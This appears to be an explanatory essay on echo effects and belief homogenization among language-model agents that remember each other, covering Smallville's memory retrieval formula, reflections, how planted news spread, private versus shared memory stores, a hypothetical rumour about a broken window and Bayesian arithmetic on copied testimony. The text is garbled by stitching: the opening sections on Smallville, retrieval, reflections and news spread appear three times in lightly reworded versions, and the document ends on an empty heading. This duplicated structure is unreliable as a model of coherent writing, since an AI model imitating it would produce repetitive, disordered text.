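# Echo effects and converging beliefs among AI agents that remember each other

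## How simulated agents remember one another

An echo effect among AI agents is a rise in the apparent support for a claim caused by the agents repeating one another. It can occur wherever programs built on language models exchange messages, store what they receive and look it up later. For example, if one agent makes a claim once and ten agents have it on file days later, anyone who asks them finds ten supporters for a claim based on one observation or none. Belief homogenization is a related effect in which the variety of beliefs across a group of agents falls, whether or not the belief they end up sharing is true.

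An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and the ability to send messages or act. The model retains nothing between calls. An agent "remembers" when the program saves text and includes it in a later prompt, so the design of the memory strongly affects what the agent can repeat.

### Smallville

The usual starting point is Smallville, a simulated town that looks like the video game The Sims. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled it with 25 characters and left them to live there for two days of game time. They call such a character a generative agent, meaning software that uses a language model to produce believable human behaviour. A generative-agent society is a population of these characters that share a world, meet and talk. (Park and colleagues add that talk of agents doing things is shorthand and implies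 no real agency. The same goes for verbs such as "hear" and "remember".)

Every character ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of early 2023. The program split a one-paragraph description of each character at the semicolons and stored each phrase as one of the character's first memories. John Lin, the pharmacist, therefore started with a good opinion of his neighbour Sam Moore that wasn't based on any event in the simulation. At each time step, the server sent every agent a description of the people and objects within its visual range, the model wrote a sentence about what the agent did next, and the game engine turned the sentence into movement. When two agents came near each other, the model's output determined whether they would talk, and the model wrote their dialogue line by line.

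Everything an agent perceived, including conversations and furniture, went into one list, the memory stream. Each record held a sentence in plain English, the time it was created and the time the program last looked it up. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture for Stanford students, Park (2024) shows a few records from the memory of Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the town's café. At 22:48:20 on 13 February 2023, Maria is chatting with Klaus, a chair is empty, and Giorgio is playing the piano. The entry about Giorgio appears three times.

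### How the program picks what to recall

The full list of records was too long for the model's prompt, and much of it was distracting. When the researchers had the model summarise all of Isabella's experiences, her answers were vague. So the program selects a few records each time the agent has to act. In this step, called retrieval, it ranks the records by three scores.

Recency starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the record. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program creates the record. It rates how poignant the event is, and the prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. Relevance measures how close the record is to the current situation. The model turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that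 point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The program then takes the cosine of the angle between them.

These scores run on different scales. The program therefore stretches each one to run from 0 to 1 across the stream, by computing (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest), and then adds them up:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. The records with the highest scores go into the prompt, as many as fit.

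Suppose someone asks Tom, who works at the town's market, who is running for mayor. Two of his records compete for retrieval. In one, which the program last retrieved 30 hours ago, Sam told Tom that he was running. In the other, Tom served a customer an hour ago. Across all of Tom's records, time since last retrieval ranges from 0 to 48 hours (recency 1.000 down to 0.786), importance from 1 to 9, and similarity to the question from 0.20 to 0.80. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the one Smallville uses.

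| | Sam said he is running for mayor | Tom served a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.860, rescaled to 0.35 | 0.995, rescaled to 0.98 |
| Importance | 7, rescaled to 0.75 | 3, rescaled to 0.25 |
| Relevance | 0.74, rescaled to 0.90 | 0.26, rescaled to 0.10 |
| Score | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The older record scores higher, so the agent retrieves it, and its recency is now measured from that retrieval. If somebody asks the same question an hour later, the record's recency is back at about 0.98 and its score rises to 2.63. A record that is retrieved often therefore stays easy to find.

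The formula doesn't measure whether a record is true or how the agent got it. If anything, the importance score favours gossip, since an accusation is more poignant than a chore and will tend to score higher.

Smallville's model is long out of date, but most retrieval-based memories still use its formula, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). The details vary. Mesa-LLM, a simulation library that borrows the design, still leaves out relevance and counts recency from when a record was written, so looking it up does not refresh it (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a subtle change in how memories are weighted can fundamentally alter what an agent does.

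### Reflections

An agent needs more than a list of observations to form general views. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a simulated student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, a version of him with only observations picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he kept passing in the corridor. To fix this, they had agents draw general conclusions from their records and store these conclusions, called reflections, as new records.

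Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The program gives the model the 100 latest records and asks for the three most salient questions they could answer. It runs retrieval on each question, then asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that support it. One insight was that Klaus, one of the agents, is dedicated to his research on gentrification. With reflections available, he chose Maria, a fellow researcher, over Wolfgang.

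Reflections are stored in the same stream as observations and ranked against them by the same formula. A reflection can also serve as evidence for the next one, so an agent can base new conclusions on earlier ones. The program stores pointers from each reflection to the records behind it. These pointers form a partial lineage, the chain from a record back to the observation or source it came from. But they only link records within one agent's list. When a supporting record is something a neighbour said, the pointers lead back to the conversation but not to the neighbour's own records, and the wording of the reflection may not mention the neighbour.

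Reflections made the agents more convincing. In a test with 100 human judges, the full design got a believability rating of 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflections and 21.2 for agents with no access to their memory stream. However, the judges ranked only believability, and an agent can be believable while confidently stating something false.

### How two pieces of news travelled

Park and colleagues planted two pieces of news in the town. At the start, only Sam's memory contained his plan to run for mayor, and only Isabella's contained her plan to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café. Two game days later, the researchers asked each of the 25 agents whether they knew there was a party and who was running for mayor. Eight agents (32%), including Sam, knew of his candidacy, and thirteen (52%), including Isabella, knew of the party.

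A language model may answer yes to a question like "Did you know there is a Valentine's Day party?" simply because the question mentions the party. The researchers therefore searched the memory of every agent that said yes for the conversation in which it heard about the party, and they found one each time. They ran the same check on a separate set of 453 answers about which agents knew each other, and six were made up. Of the twelve agents who had heard about the party from Isabella or others, five came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

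This test measured how far the news spread. Both pieces of news were true within the game, and the researchers coded the answers only as yes or no. Isabella, for instance, knew of Sam's candidacy but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed, and her answer would still count as a yes. The interviews may also undercount the agents who had received the news, because retrieval can miss a record that is in the memory stream. This happened with Rajiv, a painter who had heard about Sam's candidacy but replied that he had not been following the election closely. It also happened with Tom, who recalled that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was unsure whether there was a party.

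The figures also come from one run, and another run of the same town might have ended quite differently. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, make this complaint about the field in general. They ran a world of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions, and 32 of their 37 measures of the society as a whole were stable across the runs. In all ten worlds the agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. I expect this to matter for rumours, because many more agents could hear a remark made in the first hours than the same remark made two days later.

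## How simulated agents remember one another

An echo effect occurs when a claim appears to gain support because AI agents repeat one another. It can arise wherever programs built on language models exchange messages, store what they receive and look it up later. For example, one agent might make a claim once, and some days later ten agents have it on file. Anyone who asks them then finds ten supporters, even though the claim rests on one observation or none. Belief homogenization is a related effect in which the variety of beliefs across a group of agents falls, whether or not the belief they end up sharing is true.

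An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and the ability to send messages or act. The model retains nothing between calls. An agent "remembers" only through text that the program saved earlier and includes in the model's input, so the design of the memory strongly affects what the agent can repeat.

### Smallville

The usual starting point is Smallville, a simulated town that looks like the video game The Sims. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled it with 25 characters and left them to live there for two days of game time. They call such a character a generative agent, meaning software that uses a language model to produce believable human behaviour. A generative-agent society is a population of these characters that share a world, meet and talk. (Park and colleagues add that talk of agents doing things is shorthand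 and implies no real agency. The same goes for verbs such as "hear" and "remember".)

Every character ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of early 2023. The program split a one-paragraph description of each character at the semicolons and stored each phrase as an initial memory. John Lin, the pharmacist, therefore started with a good opinion of his neighbour Sam Moore that was not based on any event in the simulation. At each time step, the server sent every agent a description of the people and objects within its visual range, the model wrote a sentence about what the agent did next, and the game engine turned the sentence into movement. When two agents came near each other, the model determined whether they would talk and wrote their dialogue line by line.

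Everything an agent perceived, including conversations and furniture, went into one list called the memory stream. Each record held a sentence in plain English, the time it was created and the time the program last looked it up. *Architecting Generative Agents* (Park, 2024), a lecture for Stanford students, shows a few records from the memory of Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the town's café. In those from 22:48:20 on 13 February 2023, Maria is chatting with Klaus, a chair is empty, and Giorgio is playing the piano (Giorgio appears three times).

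### How the program picks what to recall

The full list was too long for the model's prompt, and much of it was a distraction. A summary of all Isabella's experiences fit, but it made her answers vague. So the program selects a few records each time the agent has to act. This step, called retrieval, ranks the records by three scores.

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program creates the record, based on how poignant the event is. The prompt puts brushing teeth at the bottom of the scale and a break-up or a college acceptance at the top. Relevance measures how close the record is to the current situation. The model turns both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings,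 and the program takes the cosine of the angle between them.

These scores run on different scales. The program therefore stretches each one to run from 0 to 1, by computing (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest), and then adds them up:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. The records with the highest scores go into the prompt, as many as fit.

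Suppose someone asks Tom, who works at the town's market, who is running for mayor. Two of his records compete for retrieval. In one, which the program last retrieved 30 hours ago, Sam told Tom he was running. In the other, Tom served a customer an hour ago. Across all of Tom's records, the time since last retrieval ranges from 0 to 48 hours (recency 1.000 down to 0.786), importance from 1 to 9, and similarity to the question from 0.20 to 0.80. This example applies Smallville's arithmetic to invented inputs.

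| | Sam said he is running for mayor | Tom served a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.860, rescaled to 0.35 | 0.995, rescaled to 0.98 |
| Importance | 7, rescaled to 0.75 | 3, rescaled to 0.25 |
| Relevance | 0.74, rescaled to 0.90 | 0.26, rescaled to 0.10 |
| Score | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The agent retrieves the older record because it scores higher, and retrieving it resets its recency. If somebody asks the same question an hour later, the record's recency is back at about 0.98 and its score rises to 2.63. A record that is retrieved often therefore stays easy to find.

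No term in the formula measures whether a record is true or how the agent got it. If anything, gossip will tend to get a higher importance score, since an accusation is more poignant than a chore.

Most retrieval-based memories still use Smallville's formula, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), although the model Smallville ran on is long out of date. The details vary, though. The episodic memory in Mesa-LLM, a simulation library that borrows the design, does not yet include relevance, and it measures recency from when a record was written, so looking a record up doesn't refresh it (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*). Even a subtle change in memory weighting can fundamentally alter how an agent acts, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

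### Reflections

Agents need to draw conclusions from their observations to form views of one another. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a simulated student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, the version of him that had only observations picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he had only met in passing. They addressed this by adding reflections, which are general conclusions that an agent draws from its records and stores as new records.

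Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The program gives the model the 100 latest records and prompts it for the three most salient questions those records could answer. It runs retrieval on each question, then prompts the model for insights, each with the numbers of the records that support it. One insight was that the agent Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, a fellow researcher, over Wolfgang.

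A reflection goes into the same stream as the observations and is scored by the same formula. It can also serve as evidence for later reflections, so an agent can base new conclusions on earlier ones. The program stores pointers from each reflection to the records that support it. These pointers form a partial lineage, the chain from a record back to the observation or source it came from. The lineage is partial because the pointers only link records within one agent's stream. If a reflection draws on something a neighbour said, its pointers lead to the conversation but not to the neighbour's own records, and the text of the reflection may not mention the neighbour.

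Reflections made the agents more believable. In a test with 100 human judges, the full design got a believability rating of 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflections and 21.2 for agents with no access to their memory stream. The judges ranked believability, not accuracy, so an agent that was confidently wrong could still rank well.

### How two pieces of news travelled

Park and colleagues gave Sam a plan to run for mayor and Isabella a plan to host a Valentine's Day party at the café, and at the start each plan was only in that agent's memory. Two game days later, the researchers asked all 25 agents whether they knew there was a party and who was running for mayor. Counting Sam and Isabella, eight agents (32%) knew of the candidacy and thirteen (52%) knew of the party.

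A question like "Did you know there is a Valentine's Day party?" suggests its own answer, and a language model may agree without having heard the news. The researchers therefore searched the memory of every agent that said yes for the conversation in which it had heard about the party, and each time they found one. They ran a similar check on 453 answers about which agents knew of each other and found that six were made up. Of the twelve agents invited to the party, five came. Of the other seven, three cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

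This test measured how far the news spread, but it provides little evidence of how accurately the agents remembered it. Both pieces of news were true within the game, and the researchers coded the answers only as yes or no. Isabella knew of Sam's candidacy but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Her answer would still count as a yes. The interviews can also miss news that an agent has heard. Rajiv, a painter, had heard about Sam's candidacy but replied that he had not been following the election closely. Tom recalled that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but was unsure whether there was a party. In both cases, the relevant record was in the agent's memory stream, but retrieval missed it.

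The figures also come from one run, and another run of the same town might have produced quite different results. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, criticise the field in general for relying on single runs. They ran a world of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions, and 32 of their 37 measures of the society as a whole were stable across the runs. In all ten worlds, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. That probably matters for rumours, since a remark made in the first hours could reach many more agents than the same remark two days later.

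Alisch and colleagues also tested how much an agent's accumulated records affect its behaviour. In each of twenty pairs of agents, they gave one agent the other's memory. The recipient's measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than when they swapped the two characters' fixed descriptions.

### Private memory and shared stores

In Smallville, every agent's memory was private. Isabella could not read Sam's memories, so she could learn of his candidacy only if somebody mentioned it. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this layout, in which knowledge passes between agents only through explicit communication, and two others. With a shared store, all agents write to and read from one pool. A hybrid keeps each agent's episodes private and pools the general lessons.

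Much of the newer work uses some form of shared store. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, only its author can read a private note, while the program adds the contents of the shared store to every agent's prompt. Commercial systems offer the same choice between private and shared memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lets several agents use one store at once, with either read-only or read-and-write access.

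*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much that choice matters. In its experiment, four agents each received a small arithmetic task and a store that looked like their own scratch space. Two of them held complementary halves of one computation, so neither could finish without a number the other had worked out. The instructions did not mention other agents. When the store was shared, both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and in 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built independently. When the interface was the same but the stores were private, there were no runs in which both submitted the right answer.

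Entries in that store had no author label, so an agent could not tell from an entry whether it or another agent had written it. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same name. The first agent looked up its result, found 77 where it had written 52, decided that the saved value was wrong and submitted 52. It could catch the error because it could redo the sum, but an agent can't check another agent's note this way when the note describes an event it did not witness.

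Many systems combine private and shared memory. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a simulated network keeps a summary that only it can read, and all agents search one simulated web. In every round, an agent searches that web, gives its neighbours its view of a claim, updates its summary and, if it accepts the claim, publishes an article supporting it. From the next round on, other agents can find the article, including those that have never exchanged a message with its author.

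### The loop in five steps

An ordinary morning in Smallville already contains the whole process. Just before heading out, Eddy Lin tells his father John that he is enjoying a composition for his music class. Eddy leaves, his mother Mei comes in and asks about him, and John passes the news on. Mei's memory now holds a record about Eddy's mood, though she has not spoken to him. In general terms:

1. Hear. An agent receives a claim in a conversation, a message or a page that another agent wrote.
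2. Store. The program saves the claim as a record, in the agent's private memory or in a shared store.
3. Retrieve. Later a question or a meeting comes up to which the record is relevant, and the program places it in the prompt.
4. Restate. The model writes a message that contains the claim, in the same or other words. This is a restatement.
5. Store again. The program saves the restatement as a new record, which retrieval can find in its turn. This is write-back.

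The fifth step feeds the third, so the number of records that contain the claim can grow each time the loop repeats. Some designers build this loop in on purpose. In *SCIOMIND*, a simulation of policy debates (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each agent writes a reflection after every simulation step on the messages it has received. Those reflections strengthen the belief that the agent falls back on when others try to change its mind.

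## How simulated agents remember one another

An echo effect among AI agents occurs when a claim appears to gain support because the agents repeat one another. It can arise wherever programs built on language models exchange messages, keep records of what they receive and look those records up later. For example, one agent may make a claim once, and some days later ten agents have it on record. The claim then appears to have ten supporters, even though it rests on one observation or none. A related effect, belief homogenization, is a fall in the variety of beliefs across a group of agents, whether or not the belief they end up sharing is true.

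An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and the ability to send messages or act. The model retains nothing between calls. The agent's memory is text that the program saved earlier and adds to the model's input, so the design of the memory strongly affects what the agent can repeat.

### Smallville

The usual starting point is Smallville, a simulated town that looks like the video game The Sims. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled it with 25 characters and left them to live there for two days of game time. They call such a character a generative agent, meaning software that uses a language model to produce believable human behaviour. A generative-agent society is a population of these characters that share a world, meet and talk. (Park and colleagues add that talk of agents doing things is shorthand and implies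 no real agency. The same goes for verbs such as "hear" and "remember".)

Every agent ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of early 2023. Each agent began as a one-paragraph description, which the program split at the semicolons, storing each phrase as an initial memory. John Lin, the pharmacist, therefore started with a good opinion of his neighbour Sam Moore that wasn't based on anything that had happened in the town. At each time step, the server sent every agent a description of the people and objects within its visual range, the model generated a sentence describing what the agent did next, and the game engine turned that sentence into movement. When two agents came near each other, the model's output determined whether they would talk, and the model generated their dialogue line by line.

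Everything an agent perceived, including conversations and furniture, went into one list, the memory stream. Each record held a sentence in plain English, the time it was created and the time the program last looked it up. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture for Stanford students, Park (2024) shows a few records from the memory of Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the town's café. At 22:48:20 on 13 February 2023, Maria is chatting with Klaus, a chair is empty, and Giorgio is playing the piano (Giorgio appears three times).

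### How the program picks what to recall

The full list was too long for the model's prompt, and much of it was a distraction. A summary of all Isabella's experiences did fit, but it made her answers vague. So the program selects a few records each time the agent has to act. This step, called retrieval, ranks the records by three scores.

Recency starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by 0.995 for each game hour since it last retrieved the record. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program creates the record. The prompt defines the scale by how poignant the event is, with brushing teeth at 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance at 10. Relevance is how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The model turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts have similar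 meanings, and the program takes the cosine of the angle between them.

These scores run on different scales. The program therefore stretches each one to run from 0 to 1, by computing (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest), and then adds them up:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. The records with the highest scores go into the prompt, as many as fit.

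Suppose someone asks Tom, who works at the town's market, who is running for mayor, and the program might retrieve either of two records. One describes Sam telling Tom that he is running, and the program last retrieved it 30 hours ago. The other describes Tom serving a customer an hour ago. Suppose also that across all of Tom's records, the time since last retrieval ranges from 0 to 48 hours (recency 1.000 down to 0.786), importance from 1 to 9, and similarity to the question from 0.20 to 0.80. These inputs are hypothetical, but the arithmetic is the same as in Smallville.

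| | Sam said he is running for mayor | Tom served a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.860, rescaled to 0.35 | 0.995, rescaled to 0.98 |
| Importance | 7, rescaled to 0.75 | 3, rescaled to 0.25 |
| Relevance | 0.74, rescaled to 0.90 | 0.26, rescaled to 0.10 |
| Score | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The older record scores higher, so the agent retrieves it, which resets its recency. If somebody asks the same question an hour later, the record's recency is back at about 0.98 and its score rises to 2.63. Records that are retrieved often therefore stay easy to retrieve.

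No term in the formula measures whether a record is true or how the agent got it. If anything, the importance score favours gossip, since an accusation is more poignant than a chore and tends to score higher.

Most retrieval-based memories still use Smallville's formula, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), although Smallville's model is long out of date. The simulation library Mesa-LLM borrows the design, but its episodic memory still lacks relevance and measures recency from when a record was written, so looking the record up does not refresh it (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a subtle change in memory weighting can fundamentally alter how an agent acts.

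### Reflections

Simulated agents need more than a list of observations to form views of one another. Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a simulated student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, the agent picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour whom Klaus only ever met in passing. Park and colleagues addressed this by adding reflections, which are general conclusions that an agent draws from its records and stores as new records.

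Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The program gives the model the 100 latest records and prompts it for the three most salient questions those records could answer. It then retrieves records for each question and prompts the model for insights, each citing its supporting records by number. One insight was that an agent named Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. With reflections available, Klaus chose to spend time with Maria, a fellow researcher, over Wolfgang.

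A reflection goes into the same stream as the observations and is ranked against them by the same formula. It can also serve as evidence for the next reflection, so an agent can base new conclusions on earlier ones. The program stores pointers from each reflection to the records behind it. These pointers give a partial lineage, where lineage is the chain from a record back to the observation or source it came from. But the pointers stay inside one agent's list. When the supporting record is something a neighbour said, they lead back only to the conversation, and the wording of the reflection may not mention the neighbour.

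Reflections made the agents more believable. In a test with 100 human judges, the full design got a believability rating of 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflections and 21.2 for agents with no access to their memory stream. However, the judges ranked believability, and an agent can be believable even when it is confidently wrong.

### How two pieces of news travelled

Park and colleagues planted two pieces of news in the town. At the start, only Sam's memory contained his plan to run for mayor, and only Isabella's contained her plan to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café. Two game days later, the researchers asked each of the 25 agents whether they knew there was a party and who was running for mayor. Eight agents (32%) knew of the candidacy and thirteen (52%) knew of the party, counting Sam and Isabella.

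A language model may answer yes to a question like "Did you know there is a Valentine's Day party?" simply because the question implies that there is one. The researchers therefore searched the memory of every agent that said yes for the conversation in which it had heard the news, and they found it each time. They ran a similar check on 453 answers about which agents knew of each other and found that six were made up. Five of the twelve agents invited to the party came. Of the seven that didn't, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go.

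The test measured how widely the two pieces of news spread, not how accurately agents recalled them. Both were true within the game, and the researchers coded the answers only as yes or no. Isabella knew of Sam's candidacy, for instance, but added in an interview that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Her answer would still count as a yes. The interviews can also miss news that an agent has heard. Rajiv, a painter, had heard about Sam's candidacy but replied that he had not been following the election closely. Tom recalled that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but was unsure whether there was a party. In both cases, the record was in the agent's memory stream, but retrieval missed it.

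The figures also come from one run, and another run of the same town might have ended quite differently. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the field in general in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran a world of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions, and 32 of their 37 society-wide measures were stable across the runs. In all ten worlds, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. This probably affects how rumours spread, since a remark made in the first hours could reach many more agents than the same remark made two days later.

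Alisch and colleagues also directly tested how much the accumulated records affect an agent's behaviour. In each of twenty pairs of agents, they gave one agent the other's memory. The recipient's measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than when they swapped the agents' fixed character descriptions.

Other successors to Smallville are larger or run for longer. *SCIOMIND* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists among them OASIS, a simulator that supports up to a million agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran its agents for 15 days of real time with three separate memories: a timestamped record of events and dialogue, diaries that the agents write for themselves, and a file on every other agent with labels for alliance, conflict and trust. An agent can consult these labels without going back to the events behind them.

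### Private memory and shared stores

In Smallville, each agent's memory was private. Isabella could not read Sam's memories, so she could learn of his candidacy only if somebody told her. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this layout and two others. In one, all agents write to and read from a shared pool. In the other, a hybrid, agents keep their episodic memories private and pool general lessons. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) sorts current systems in much the same way.

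In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, only the agent that wrote a private note can read it, while the program adds the shared store to every agent's prompt. Commercial systems offer a similar choice. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a product in which several agents can work on one store at once, with either read-only or read-write access.

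*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the choice between shared and private memory matters. Four agents each received a small arithmetic task and a store that looked like their own scratch space. Two of them held complementary halves of one computation, so neither could finish without a number the other had worked out. The instructions didn't mention other agents. With a shared store, both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment, and in 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built independently. They never did when the stores were private and the interface was the same.

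Entries in that store did not name their author, so an agent had no label to distinguish its own notes from those of other agents. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same name. When the first agent looked up its result, it found 77 instead of the 52 it had written, decided that the saved value was wrong and submitted 52. It could catch the error because it could redo the sum. An agent reading another agent's note about an event it did not witness cannot check the note this way.

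Some systems have both private and shared memory. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated network in which each agent keeps a summary that only it can read, and all agents search one simulated web. In every round, an agent searches the web, tells its neighbours its view of a claim, updates its summary and, if it accepts the claim, publishes an article supporting it. From the next round on, other agents can find the article, including those that have never exchanged a message with its author.

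### The loop in five steps

An ordinary morning in Smallville already contains most of the process. Just before heading out, Eddy Lin tells his father John that he is enjoying a composition for his music class. Eddy leaves, his mother Mei comes in and asks about him, and John passes the news on. Mei's memory now holds a record about Eddy's mood, though she has not spoken to him. In general terms:

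1. Hear. An agent receives a claim in a conversation, a message or a page that another agent wrote.
2. Store. The program saves the claim as a record, in the agent's private memory or in a shared store.
3. Retrieve. Later a question or a meeting comes up to which the record is relevant, and the program places it in the prompt.
4. Restate. The model writes a message that contains the claim, in the same or other words. This is a restatement.
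5. Store again. The program saves the restatement as a new record, which retrieval can find in its turn. This is write-back.

The fifth step feeds the third, and the number of records that contain the claim can grow with each pass through the loop. Some designers create such a loop on purpose. In the policy debates that Yang and colleagues simulate, each agent writes a reflection after every step on the messages it has received. The stored reflections then strengthen the position the agent returns to when others try to persuade it.

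### Ana, Ben and the shop window

In a hypothetical town like Smallville, a shop has a broken window one morning. No agent saw it break, but Ana saw Ben walk past the shop late the evening before, and she tells Carla that he may have broken it. The program saves the remark in Carla's private memory. At noon, Dev asks Carla whether she has heard about the window. The remark goes into her prompt ahead of everything else from that morning because it matches the question, it is only a few hours old, and the model gave it a high importance score for concerning a crime. Carla tells Dev, Dev tells Ella, and Ana tells Farid. By nightfall, all five have a record about Ben and the window.

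The town may also have a notice board that serves as a shared store, which every agent can read and write to. If Dev posts a line about Ben there, agents who have never met Ana can retrieve it and mention it in their own conversations. The only evidence of whether Ben broke the window is still that Ana saw him outside the shop, because the later conversations add no new observations.

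## Why agreement among agents who copy each other proves little

By nightfall in that hypothetical town, five agents have a record about Ben and the broken window, and a visitor who interviews them will hear the same suspicion five times. How much those five reports should change the visitor's belief depends on where the agents got the suspicion. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies the difference.

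### One report counted five times

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose the visitor starts with odds of 1 to 9 that Ben broke the window, and that an agent who looks into the matter will blame Ben 80% of the time if he did it and 20% of the time if he didn't. That agent's accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

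If all five agents looked into it separately, the odds become

(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1024/9, a probability of about 0.99.

If Ana looked into it and the other four repeated what they heard, the odds become

(1/9) × 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4/9, a probability of about 0.31.

A copy multiplies the odds by 1 because the copier would have said the same thing whether or not Ben was guilty. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved this in general form while asking how a layperson should weigh a crowd of experts who agree. If X already believes a claim, what Y's agreement adds depends on one ratio:

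P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

A guru's blind follower accepts all of the guru's beliefs, true or false, so both probabilities are 1 and so is their ratio. A follower who accepts only 40% of the guru's beliefs also adds no evidence if they are just as likely to accept the false ones as the true ones. Retrieval in Smallville nearly meets this condition, because none of its three scores depends on whether a record is true.

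The figure of 0.31 applies if the visitor knows who copied whom. A visitor who only suspects copying should still be far less confident than 0.99. Say there is a 10% chance that four of the five copied Ana and a 90% chance that they all looked for themselves. If Ben is innocent, five accusations have a probability of 0.2 with copying and about 1 in 3,000 without it, so unanimity is itself a reason to suspect copying. Averaging over both possibilities gives the five accusations a probability of 0.375 if Ben is guilty and 0.020 if he is innocent. The ratio is about 18 instead of 1,024, so the visitor's confidence in Ben's guilt should be 0.67.

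### Copies that carry some evidence

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has objected that people often rely on others critically, and that their agreement then counts for something. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett examines this objection using a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checks the answer first and has a 50% chance of catching and correcting a mistake, he repeats every right answer but only half of the wrong ones. His agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2. In Ben's case, one report plus one repetition checked in this way would bring the probability to 0.47, compared with 0.64 for two separate reports.

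Barnett argues that an opinion adds nothing if you could already predict it with certainty from the other opinions. In one of his examples, Dawn asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may well be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds nothing for someone who already has the other three. Similarly, an agent that reads a shared store and writes down the majority view adds nothing for someone who already has the opinions in that store.

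In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule, arguing that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that this matters for how we should treat rumours. The multiplication does hold whenever the two probabilities in Goldman's ratio are equal, so in practice it matters how often those who repeat a claim have filtered it first. This is hard to find out with people, but with AI agents an experimenter can plant true and false versions of the same remark and count how often the agents pass on each.

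### Information cascades

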